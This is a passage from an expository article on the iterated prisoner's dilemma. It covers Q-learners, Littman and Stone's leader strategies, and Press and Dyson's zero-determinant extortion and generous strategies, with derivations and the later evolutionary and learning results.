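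Mutual defection becomes permanent only if the Q-values fall below a threshold. By Wunder and colleagues' formula, the threshold is about 1.2 when γ = 0 and ε = 0.1. They ran a simulation with these parameters, a learning rate of 0.0001 and starting Q-values high enough to avoid falling below the threshold. The two players averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 a round. Learners that instead adjusted their probability of cooperating to raise their immediate payoff ended in mutual defection and earned 1 a round.

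The spells of cooperation last for a time proportional to 1/ε, so in games where the cycle persists, the players cooperate almost all the time when exploration is rare enough. Waltman and Kaymak proved that ε-greedy learners with α = 1 instead defect almost all the time when exploration is rare. The two results are compatible because the learning rates are at opposite ends of the range, but together they make it hard to defend any general claim about how Q-learners without memory behave.

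The cycle might not last in practice. Wunder and colleagues' model has infinitely small learning steps, which remove chance from the process. With steps of ordinary size, an unlucky run could push both players below the threshold, where they would tend to stay. This may partly explain Xu and Zhao's later result that only mutual defection is stable in the long run.

Starting values matter in either case. Wunder and colleagues generally assumed that Q-values start at the highest level the payoffs allow, a common choice that makes a learner try every action for a while. In their model, this can make cooperation return repeatedly, but a learner without memory cannot punish defection, so cooperation never becomes stable.

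### People playing the same game

Human players often do better than these learners. Erev and Roth's *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (2007) discusses an experiment by Rapoport and Chammah in which pairs of people played 300 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The payoffs were 10 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −10 for being exploited. Players cooperated on about 30% of moves in the second block of 50 rounds and on over 50% in the last block.

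Erev and Roth call the models that fail here "foresight-free". Such a model favours actions that have earned high payoffs so far and ignores how a move affects the other player's next move. It predicts that cooperation will fall with experience, for the reason given above for learners without memory. Waltman and Kaymak's condition is also far from being met for these payoffs, since R − P is 2 and 2(P − S) is 18.

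A later experiment by H. Danieli, which Erev and Roth also describe, tested whether people cooperated because they had a fixed partner. One group repeated the original design on computers, and cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds. In the other group, the experimenter randomly re-matched four participants after every round. Cooperation over the same rounds was only 15%, and participants behaved much more like the simple models. The payoffs and the number of rounds were the same in both groups, so the difference is strong evidence that people were responding to the prospect of meeting the same partner again.

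People can also learn to cooperate when they know the number of rounds, although by backward induction they should defect in every round. In a study by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth, participants played a series of ten-round games, each with a new partner. With experience, they learned to cooperate in the first few rounds and defect in the last ones. More variable payoffs slowed learning and reduced cooperation, because cooperating earns less when the other player is slow to learn it.

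These results don't show that reinforcement learning in general is a poor model of people, because Q-learners can have the memory that reciprocity requires and the foresight-free models lack. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) reports that simulations of Q-learners with one round of memory helped predict when pairs of people would cooperate. It counts a pair of strategies as cooperative if they restore cooperation after mutual defection and never leave one player repeatedly exploited. Q-learners are still much slower than people, who reached 65% cooperation within 300 rounds. Waltman and Kaymak needed 500,000 rounds to get reliable results from their learners.

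### Bully and Godfather

Erev and Roth suggest that people in fixed pairs also teach each other, which an ordinary Q-learner does not try to do. Littman and Stone had already built this idea into two strategies in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001). They call a Q-learner a follower because it looks for the best reply to whatever its opponent does. Their own strategies are leaders, which take the follower's response into account when choosing a move.

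Bully always plays the same action, the one that earns it the most if the follower gives its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower's best reply to either action is to defect, so Bully defects as well.

Godfather picks a pair of actions that would give both players more than each could guarantee itself alone, and opens with its own action from that pair. It plays that action again after any round in which the follower plays the other one. After any other round, it punishes the follower by playing the action that limits the follower to the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection, so Godfather is the same as tit-for-tat.

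Littman and Stone tested both leaders against two Q-learners, one with no memory and one that remembered only its own last move. Both learners had α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 and chose at random in 10% of rounds. Each game lasted 30,000 rounds with the conventional payoffs. The table shows what the learner's opponent earned per round over the last 5,000 rounds, averaged over 100 games.

| Learner | Opponent: same kind of learner | Opponent: Bully | Opponent: Godfather |
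|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Remembers its own last move | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |

Two players who defected except when exploring would average about 1.15, so pairs of learners did little better than permanent defection. Godfather did far better against the learner with memory, and the learner also benefited. Scores fell slightly short of 3 because of exploration.

The learner succeeded because Godfather's next move depends only on the learner's last move, which is what this learner remembers. Ignoring exploration, after a round in which it cooperated, cooperating again is worth 30 and defecting is worth 29.3. After a round in which it defected, cooperating is worth 27 and defecting is worth 25.3. Two learners of this type cannot give each other this incentive, because neither sees the other's moves and so neither can reward cooperation or punish defection. This fits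 the earlier explanation of why memory alone is not enough.

The learner without memory cannot connect Godfather's defection with its own. Its results varied widely between games. According to AT&T Labs slides on the same experiments, Godfather got it to cooperate for short periods. Sandholm and Crites's finding that Q-learners play optimally against tit-for-tat therefore does not extend to every learner without memory.

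Bully gained almost nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, since its score of 1.20 came from the learner's exploratory cooperation. It did much better in chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3, a lone defector got 3.5, a lone cooperator got 1.5, and mutual defection gave each player 1. The best reply to permanent defection is therefore to cooperate. Bully averaged about 3.37 against either learner, and a learner that cooperated except when exploring would get about 1.48.

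In the prisoner's dilemma, Littman and Stone's leaders could either defect for little gain or offer an equal bargain. Littman and Stone suggested that a third strategy might score higher than tit-for-tat against the learner without memory by teaching it to cooperate, exploiting it for several rounds, and then teaching it again. Designing such a strategy would take detailed knowledge of the learner's parameters and update rule. Otherwise, they thought one could argue that tit-for-tat's score was the most a player could reasonably expect, because they saw no way to make an opponent repeatedly accept the payoff of 0.

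## 2012: Strategies that extort a payoff-maximising opponent

In 2012, the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found fixed memory-one strategies that need no detailed knowledge of how an opponent learns. Littman and Stone had thought such knowledge necessary to beat tit-for-tat's score against a learner. A player using one of these strategies can hold its opponent's average payoff at a chosen level, or keep its own gains at a fixed multiple of the opponent's. In the second case, an opponent that seeks its best long-run reply ends up cooperating in every round, although it is exploited in many of them.

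### From two strategies to average payoffs

Player X cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is X's move. Player Y's probabilities, q₁ to q₄, follow the same order but with Y's move first, so Y cooperates with probability q₃ after a round that X records as CD. The players choose independently, so the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of their two moves. The table gives these probabilities for the next round, with X's move first.

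| Last round | next CC | next CD | next DC | next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

This is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Over a long match, the four outcomes take up fixed shares of the rounds, v₁ to v₄. For most pairs of strategies, these shares do not depend on how the match began. If the outcomes have probabilities v₁ to v₄ in one round, the table gives them the same probabilities in the next. X's average payoff is x = Rv₁ + Sv₂ + Tv₃ + Pv₄, and Y's is y = Rv₁ + Tv₂ + Sv₃ + Pv₄.

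Press and Dyson wrote these averages as determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables of numbers. A determinant is zero if one column of its table is a multiple of another, and it does not change when one column is added to another.

1. Subtract 1 from each entry on the table's diagonal. The balance condition now means that multiplying any column by the shares v₁ to v₄, entry by entry, and adding up gives zero.
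2. Replace the last column with any four numbers f₁ to f₄, and call the determinant D(f). It has the form w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄, where the weights w do not depend on f.
3. If f equals one of the first three columns, two columns are the same and D(f) is zero. Each row of the altered table adds up to zero, so its original last column is minus the sum of the other three, and D is zero for that column too. The weights w therefore meet the same balance condition as the shares v. If only one set of shares meets it, w is proportional to v.
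4. X's average payoff is therefore D(R, S, T, P) divided by D(1, 1, 1, 1). The division rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Adding the first column to the second and third leaves the determinant unchanged, and most of the terms cancel:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
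| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

Column 2 now contains only X's probabilities, and column 3 only Y's. Suppose X wants the two averages to satisfy Ax + By + K = 0 for some constants A, B and K. The left-hand side is a determinant of this form, with A(R, S, T, P) + B(R, T, S, P) + K(1, 1, 1, 1) as column 4, divided by D(1, 1, 1, 1). If X chooses its four probabilities so that column 2 equals column 4, the determinant is zero whatever Y does. Press and Dyson call this a zero-determinant strategy.

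X cannot enforce every relation this way because its probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. The first two entries of column 2 must therefore lie between −1 and 0, and the last two between 0 and 1.

### A shorter proof

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a proof without determinants, which he credits to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. It rests on how often X switches between its two moves. X cannot switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between, so over any number of rounds the two kinds of switch differ by at most one. In the long run they are equally frequent:

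(1 − p₁)v₁ + (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄

The left side is the share of rounds after which X switches to defection, and the right side is the share after which it switches to cooperation. Moving everything to one side shows that the entries of column 2, each multiplied by its share in v, add up to zero. If those entries equal A(R, S, T, P) + B(R, T, S, P) + K(1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is Ax + By + K, so Ax + By + K = 0.

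The argument does not use Y's probabilities, so the relation holds even if Y remembers the whole match, changes its strategy every round or runs a learning algorithm. The proof also covers pairs of strategies for which the determinant formula fails because the long-run shares depend on the opening moves.

### Fixing the opponent's score

Press found the first of these strategies by accident, as he recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He was using a computer to search for pairs of memory-one strategies where neither player would gain by switching to another strategy. His program relied on a player's strategy always affecting that player's score, and it kept crashing at points where this was false, all of which lay on a plane. Press showed the problem to Dyson, who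 sent back the general solution a day later.

At these points, one player has fixed the other's score. To do this, X sets A to zero, so that the relation contains only y. With the conventional payoffs, X can choose p₁ close to 1 and p₄ close to 0, and the other two probabilities follow:

p₂ = 2p₁ − 1 − p₄ and p₃ = (1 − p₁ + 3p₄)/2

Y's average is then [(1 − p₁)P + p₄R]/(1 − p₁ + p₄), a weighted average of P and R. For example, the strategy (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) holds Y's average at 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two-thirds of rounds, and Y averages 2/3 × 3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of rounds, and Y averages 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2.

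X can set Y's score to any level from P to R. Shulman (2012) explains these limits in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Y can secure at least P by always defecting and can keep its score at or below R by always cooperating, so X cannot set it outside this range.

The same reasoning shows why X cannot fix its own score. X gets at most P against a permanent defector and at least R against a permanent cooperator, and no single score meets both conditions. The equations have one solution, (1, 1, 0, 0), but a player using it repeats its opening move forever, and its score still depends on the opponent. A player who fixes its opponent's score also leaves its own score dependent on what the opponent does. In the example above, X gets 3.67 if Y always cooperates and 0.75 if Y always defects.

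A learner facing such a strategy earns the same long-run payoff however it plays, so it has no reason to prefer one way of playing over another. Press and Dyson suggest that X could use this to train Y. X might raise or lower Y's payoff according to some property of Y's last thousand moves, and Y would adapt to that artificial incentive. X would have to change its strategy slowly, because it can judge Y's behaviour only from averages.

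Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund say in the Edge discussion that they already knew of strategies, later called equalizers, that fix an opponent's payoff. The wider class of strategies that link the two players' payoffs was new to them.

### Extortion

Extortion strategies belong to that wider class. Call the amount by which a player's average exceeds P its surplus. An extortion strategy enforces

x − P = χ(y − P)

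The extortion factor χ is at least 1. At χ = 1 the players get equal scores, and at χ = 3 X's surplus is three times Y's.

The strategy for χ = 3 follows from the two players' surpluses in the four outcomes. With the conventional payoffs, X's surplus is 2, −1, 4 and 0, and Y's is 2, 4, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times Y's surplus from X's gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. Dividing these by 13 or any larger number makes them valid entries for column 2. Press and Dyson divide by 26, which gives −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0. Adding 1 to the first two entries gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

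An extortioner therefore sometimes defects after mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. But it always defects after mutual defection, so only Y can restart cooperation. In the long run, X must switch to defection as often as it switches to cooperation, which requires 4v₁ + 13v₂ = 7v₃. This is equivalent to x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. X moves from CC to DC with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so it spends 7/11 of rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11. The next table shows that the payoffs against other opponents fall on the same line.

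| Y's strategy | X's average | Y's average | X's surplus | Y's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 2.36 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Repeat the sequence C, C, D | 3.05 | 1.68 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |

Tit-for-tat ends at 1 because X eventually defects, tit-for-tat copies the defection, and neither cooperates again once both have defected. Shulman compares this to refusing an unfair offer, although a tit-for-tat player is only following its rule.

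No strategy earns Y more than always cooperating. Y's best result on the line is the farthest point the payoffs allow, which lies between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and those for Y cooperating alone. A long match can average out to that point only if Y cooperates in almost every round. X has in effect removed Y's dilemma, because Y can raise its own score only by raising X's score three times as much.

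X's gains are limited, because it has to leave Y a reason to cooperate. The next table shows both averages when Y always cooperates.

| χ | X's average | Y's average | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| no upper limit | 4.33 | 1 | 5.33 |

As χ grows, X's average payoff approaches 13/3, while Y's falls toward 1, which Y could get by always defecting. Raising χ from 3 to 10 gains X only 0.4 a round but cuts Y's surplus over always defecting by two-thirds. A victim that learns by trial and error would find this smaller surplus harder to detect.

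The number by which X divides the entries affects how quickly X responds to Y, but not these averages. Dividing by 13 instead of 26 gives (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces the same relation with faster rewards and punishments. Tit-for-tat is also an extreme member of the family. At χ = 1 the entries are 0, −5, 5 and 0, and dividing by 5, the smallest possible number, gives (1, 0, 1, 0).

### Why a longer memory does not help

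A longer memory does not help a victim, Y, against an opponent, X, that looks back only one round. Press and Dyson's memory theorem shows that whatever longer-memory strategy Y uses, some memory-one strategy would give the same scores. That strategy's four probabilities of cooperating are how often Y cooperated after each of the four outcomes over the whole match, averaged over everything else Y remembered. Since X's choice depends only on the last outcome, the rest of Y's memory has the same effect on X as a random number generator.

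The table's opponent that repeats C, C, D must remember its own last two moves. Against this extortioner, it cooperates after about 38% of rounds in which both players cooperated, about 56% of those in which it cooperated alone, and all rounds in which it defected. A memory-one player with the strategy (0.38, 0.56, 1, 1) would average the same 1.68 and give X the same 3.05. Y usually has to play or simulate the match to find these frequencies.

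Press and Dyson also showed that Y cannot escape by changing its strategy every round to keep the chain from settling, because its average behaviour after each outcome is again equivalent to a fixed strategy.

The economist Drew Fudenberg told Press that the theorem is not very surprising. Rounds of a repeated game have no physical link, so a player has a reason to respond to the past only if its opponent does. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) extended this idea in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. If one player responds only to the other's last n moves, the other can find a best reply that depends only on its own last n moves. Against any memory-one strategy, there is always a best reply that remembers one round and never randomises, according to earlier results cited in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026).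 A victim of extortion therefore needs to compare only sixteen strategies to find a best reply.

A longer memory does not let X enforce more payoff relations either. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) proved in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that X can enforce any enforceable relation between expected payoffs using only Y's last move and X's own previous probability of cooperating.

The theorem applies to a victim facing a fixed strategy, so it does not mean that memory is always useless. If X might change its strategy, Y can use a long memory to work out what X is doing and to punish it over many rounds.

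### An opponent that adjusts its strategy

The relation also holds when both players always defect and neither earns a surplus, so X gains only if Y moves toward cooperation. Press and Dyson tested this with χ = 5 and an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to its four probabilities, each raising its own score. They plotted ten runs, which differed in how easily Y could change each probability. In all ten, Y reached its maximum score of 1.59 and X scored 3.94, and many further runs had the same outcome.

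Suppose that Y, which always defects, tries cooperating once after mutual defection. It earns 0 instead of 1 in that round. Y then goes back to defecting, but X may start cooperating, and does so for 3/7 of a round on average. Each round in which X cooperates brings Y 5 instead of 1, so Y's expected gain is 4 × 3/7, or about 1.71, against a loss of 1. Cooperating more often after mutual defection therefore raises Y's payoff, at first because Y sometimes exploits the extortioner. Further small improvements lead Y toward full cooperation.

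Based on the simulations, Press and Dyson thought it likely that every such path leads to full cooperation, at least for the conventional payoffs, but they did not prove it. Their formula shows that other payoffs can change the result. The first step away from always defect raises Y's score only if T + S is greater than 2P. If P is close enough to R, this condition fails, and a Y that starts out defecting has no reason to try cooperation.

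They call a player that adjusts its strategy in this way "evolutionary". Nowak and Sigmund object that a single player adapts rather than evolves, since evolution requires a population. The distinction matters because a player that succeeds in a population becomes more likely to meet copies of itself. Later studies tested extortion in populations and on people, and others trained agents that learned to extort.

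The result also depends on what the learner can represent. A Q-learner that remembers the last round can find its best reply to any fixed memory-one strategy, including an extortionate one. A no-regret learner that evaluates single actions ends up defecting in almost every round, so the extortioner does too, and each gets a payoff of 1 per round.

The victim's best reply also depends on how much it discounts later payoffs. Against (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), always cooperating is the best reply only if the victim's discount factor γ is at least about 0.893, which the common setting of γ = 0.9 barely meets. With the faster version, (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), the threshold falls to about 0.771. If both players discount by the same γ, X can adjust its probabilities so that the 3-to-1 relation holds for discounted payoffs. By Dimou and McAvoy's formula, this requires γ to be at least 9/13, or about 0.69,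 and X has to open with defection. They also show that no strategy can enforce equal scores in the discounted game, because a tit-for-tat player never makes up for the first time it is exploited.

### Commitment and refusal

Press and Dyson contrast the adapting player with one that has a "theory of mind", meaning that it regards X as also able to change strategy. They argue that for such a player, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

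X's extortion factor, χ, is a proposal that Y can accept by cooperating or refuse by defecting. At χ = 3, Y receives a surplus of 0.91 a round if it accepts and none if it refuses, and a refusal makes X lose 2.73 a round. If Y refuses, it gives up some payoff now in the hope that X will reduce χ, perhaps to 1. At χ = 10, Y loses only 0.31 a round by refusing and X loses 3.13, so a greedier X has more to lose from a refusal.

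Whether it makes sense for Y to refuse depends on whether X will respond. Press and Dyson imagine X setting its strategy and going to lunch. If Y knows this, defecting only lowers Y's own score, but if X is still watching, Y's defection may persuade it to offer better terms. Shulman notes that a player with a theory of mind can also be described as using a single strategy with a very long memory. The relevant difference is whether a player tries to influence the other's later moves.

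Extortion thus works against a rational opponent only if X is committed to its strategy and Y takes that strategy as fixed and cares enough about later rounds. Y then maximises its payoff by cooperating. But if Y doubts X's commitment, it may have good reason to refuse, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

X must also keep its commitment to extortion even though, once Y always cooperates, X could get 5 a round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. Extortion and unconditional cooperation are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although Y is playing its best reply. The folk theorem allows an equilibrium with the same unequal payoffs, but Y would have to punish X for taking more than its agreed share. If X switches to always defecting and Y keeps learning, Y will start defecting too, and both will get only 1 a round. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that extortioners need to be "stubborn"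 to benefit for long.

Akin suggests a better response for the victim than giving in. Y can commit to a generous strategy that gives X the full payoff of 3 only if both cooperate. One such strategy, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), keeps Y's shortfall from 3 at twice X's. Against the χ = 3 extortioner, Y then averages 1.4 and X averages 2.2. Y does worse than the 1.91 it would get from giving in, but X could now raise its score to 3 by cooperating. The outcome then depends on which player adapts first.

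### When both players extort

If neither adapts and both extort, neither gains anything. Suppose X enforces x − P = χ(y − P), and Y enforces y − P = χ′(x − P) with its own factor χ′. Substituting one equation into the other gives

x − P = χχ′(x − P)

If either factor is above 1, two extortioners can both enforce their factors only when x = y = P. With two factors of 3, for example, X's surplus over P would have to be nine times itself, so it must be zero. Sooner or later the two players defect in the same round, and after that neither ever cooperates again. With the conventional payoffs, each then gets 1 per round. Extortioners therefore do worse as extortion spreads through a population, because they meet one another more often.

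Press proposes a different arrangement for two players who both understand zero-determinant strategies. Each fixes the other's score at R, for example with the strategy (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3), so both average 3. Neither can raise its own score by deviating, because the other player controls that score. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time.

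The agreement is fragile because a player who breaks it loses nothing at first. A player who always defects against (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3) still averages 3, while its partner falls to 0.5. Akin points out that against strategies of this kind, the other player can earn R without cooperating and so has no incentive to cooperate. Only the threat of retaliation provides one, so both players have to keep watching their scores and be ready to change strategy. An extortioner, by contrast, benefits from being unable or unwilling to respond.

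## 2012 to 2023: Extortion tested on populations, adaptive players and people

In Press and Dyson's analysis, the victim faces a single extortioner with a fixed strategy. Other researchers soon put extortion strategies into evolving populations, worked out how different learners respond to them, and had people play against them. The strategies still enforced the predicted relation between the two players' payoffs, but whether they were profitable depended on the opponents and their goals.

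### Extortioners in one population

Two extortioners each get only P when they play each other, so an extortioner's average payoff falls as extortion spreads. Adami and Hintze (2012) argued in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion therefore cannot last.

With the conventional payoffs, a population of χ = 3 extortioners averages 1 point per round. A lone Pavlov player among them averages 1.45, so the extortioners start to copy it. In a Pavlov population, where everyone averages 3, a lone extortioner averages only 2.36. Pavlov therefore spreads from any mixture of the two, even though the extortioner outscores it in every match between them.

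Extortioners do better among unconditional cooperators, earning 3.73 a round from them. They cannot drive the cooperators out, because a cooperator still earns 1.91 a round from an extortioner. The population settles at four extortioners for every five cooperators. Always defect can then invade, since it averages 3.22 in this mixture, compared with 2.52 for the residents.

Adami and Hintze ran their simulations with a strategy, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), that fixes every opponent's score at 2, including that of its own copies. Against Pavlov it earns 2.45, so again it wins each match, but two Pavlov players earn 3 each when they meet. The simulated population had 1,024 players, each playing eight others chosen at random. At each step, new players copying successful strategies replaced 0.1% of the population. Pavlov took over whether the score-fixing strategy started with 40% or 60% of the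 players.

Mutation also works against the score-fixing strategy. One cooperative strategy, which cooperates after mutual defection 42% of the time, cannot displace it in a direct contest, because the score-fixing strategy earns 2.125 against the cooperative one, which earns only 2.11 against itself. But when Adami and Hintze let the probabilities of cooperating mutate, the score-fixing population evolved into that cooperative strategy. Mutants of a zero-determinant strategy are usually not zero-determinant themselves, and the original does poorly against many of them.

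The strategy could survive if its users recognised one another, for example by a visible tag, and cooperated among themselves. It would then outcompete the always-defect strategy once it made up more than 20% of the population. If defectors also learned to recognise and cooperate with one another, that threshold would rise to 69%.

Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can help cooperation get started. They used the simplified game with b = 3 and c = 1, extortioners with χ = 2, and players who tend to copy others with higher payoffs. When the only strategies were always defect and Pavlov, the population spent most of its time defecting. Adding extortioners moved the population to Pavlov if it was large enough.

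Extortioners can do this because they earn the same as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common by chance. Pavlov then displaces them, as long as the population has more than 1 + χ members. Tit-for-tat had the same role in earlier models. Extortioners were never the most common strategy.

Extortion does better in very small populations. In a population of two, each player's opponent is also its only rival, so all that matters is outscoring that opponent. Hilbe and colleagues allowed every memory-one strategy and tried ten million mutants. Populations spent more time near extortion than chance would predict only if they had about ten members or fewer. Larger populations moved toward Pavlov-like strategies and earned more.

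### Extortion between two populations

Extortioners don't meet one another if their opponents belong to a separate population. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts (organisms that live in or on it), and again set b = 3 and c = 1. Everyone started by cooperating unconditionally. The outcome depended on how fast each side evolved.

When both sides evolved at the same speed, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by defecting against hosts that had not yet adapted. But over 1,000 host generations, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and the symbionts evolved to cooperate with them. The hosts ended with more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage of slow evolution the Red King effect.

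The hosts' slowness acts as a commitment, because they cannot switch to always defecting before the symbionts respond. The published graphs show one typical run at each of the two speeds, so readers cannot tell from them how large the difference in speed must be for this to work.

### Generous strategies

Extortion has a mirror image among the zero-determinant strategies. A generous strategy enforces

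R − x = χ(R − y)

with χ above 1. Its user, X, falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by χ times as much as the opponent does, so it never outscores anyone. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. For χ = 3 and the conventional payoffs, one such strategy is (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11).

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which zero-determinant strategies can hold a population of N players. They called a strategy robust if no mutant replaces it more often than a mutation with no effect on payoffs would. They assumed weak selection, meaning that payoff differences only slightly affect who copies whom. In the simplified game, the robust zero-determinant strategies are exactly the generous ones with

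χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

(Their own χ is the inverse of the one here.) The limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 in large populations.

The limit of 2 follows from a short calculation. In a large population, residents G resist a mutant M if M's payoff against M, plus twice its payoff against G, is no more than G's payoff against M, plus twice its payoff against G. Two residents earn R each, and two mutants can average at most R. If a mutant falls short of R by d against a resident, the resident falls short by χd. The condition becomes

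R + 2(R − d) ≤ (R − χd) + 2R

which simplifies to χ ≤ 2 when d is positive. A successful generous strategy therefore gives way to defectors, but not by too much.

The same proof shows that robust generous strategies can displace any zero-determinant strategy that does not sustain mutual cooperation, including extortion. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, each starting from extortion, with b = 3 and c = 1. When they allowed only zero-determinant strategies, the populations on average moved to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies in a second set of simulations, large populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

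Hilbe and colleagues had found that evolution does not favour zero-determinant strategies as a class. The two results are compatible, because the class includes both extortion, which does badly, and generosity, which does well. Stewart and Plotkin's populations also spent much more time near Pavlov than chance would predict, although Pavlov is not robust by their definition. Which strategy did best varied with population size, mutation rate and the available strategies.

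In Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 strategies, winning matches again did not mean scoring well. An extortioner with χ = 2 won 85% of its matches but ranked 200th, with 1.82 points a turn, while a generous strategy that won none ranked 31st, with 2.72. The top scorers, several of which remember more than one round, cooperated with strong opponents and behaved like extortioners toward weak ones. Press and Dyson's memory theorem compares scores against one given opponent, so it does not rule out this benefit of a longer memory in a tournament, where players gain by telling opponents apart.

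### Whether an improving learner always gives in

Press and Dyson had in mind a single adapting opponent rather than an evolving population. They conjectured from simulations that such an opponent would end up cooperating fully. Chen and Zinger proved a stronger version of this conjecture in 2014. Mirani and McAvoy (2021) summarise that result in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, then test it where its conditions do not hold.

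The theorem concerns adapting paths, along which the learner's payoff rises continually until no small change of strategy can raise it further. The opponent must use a fixed zero-determinant strategy under which the two players' payoffs rise together, which covers extortion, generosity and equal shares. If 2P < T + S < 2R, every adapting path leads to the highest payoff the learner can get, and the learner reaches it by cooperating. The conventional payoffs satisfy this condition, since 2 < 5 < 6.

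*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extended the theorem to players who discount later rounds.

1. The two payoffs rise and fall together, so a change that raises the extortioner's payoff also raises the learner's.
2. The four probabilities of cooperating after each outcome never pull the wrong way: raising any one of them never lowers the payoffs, whatever the other three are.
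3. The probability of cooperating in the first round can pull the wrong way at the start, but once the other four have risen, raising it also pays.

A learner that keeps improving therefore cannot stop before it reaches full cooperation. The discounted theorem requires the same condition on payoffs and a γ above the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). This bound is 1/2 for the conventional payoffs. The extortioner must also choose its strategy to suit that γ.

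Outside these conditions, a learner can get stuck in defection. Mirani and McAvoy simulated a learner that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. They used the payoffs T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, which still define a prisoner's dilemma but make T + S less than 2P. They tested 100 zero-determinant strategies with χ from 1 to 20, starting the learner from 100 random strategies against each. Against every opponent, some learners ended up in permanent defection, with an average of about 15% of learners doing so. Mutual defection gives a relatively high payoff in this game, so the first steps toward cooperation lower the learner's payoff.

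The other boundary matters less here, because a game with T + S above 2R falls outside the usual definition of the dilemma. With T = 7, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, players who take turns defecting earn more than players who always cooperate. Against one fair strategy, about 84% of 100,000 learners found the best reply, which earns 2.79 a round, and the rest settled on replies that earn 2.67 or 2.

A more serious limit is that the opponent's strategy must be zero-determinant. Mirani and McAvoy returned to the conventional payoffs and gave the opponent the strategy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), which keeps up mutual cooperation but rarely forgives. The learner earns 2.57 a round by cooperating and 1.06 by defecting, but about 61% of the learners ended up defecting. Defection reduced the opponent's average payoff even more, from 3.29 to 0.99.

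Cases like this were a minority of the sampled strategies, but they show that a learner may not find cooperation even when it is the best reply. Larger random steps helped on average, although in about 16% of the comparisons more randomness lowered the learner's average payoff.

All these learners use the exact effect of a small strategy change on their long-run payoff. A Q-learner has only estimates, and its payoff can fall as it corrects them, so it need not follow an adapting path.

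### People against extortioners

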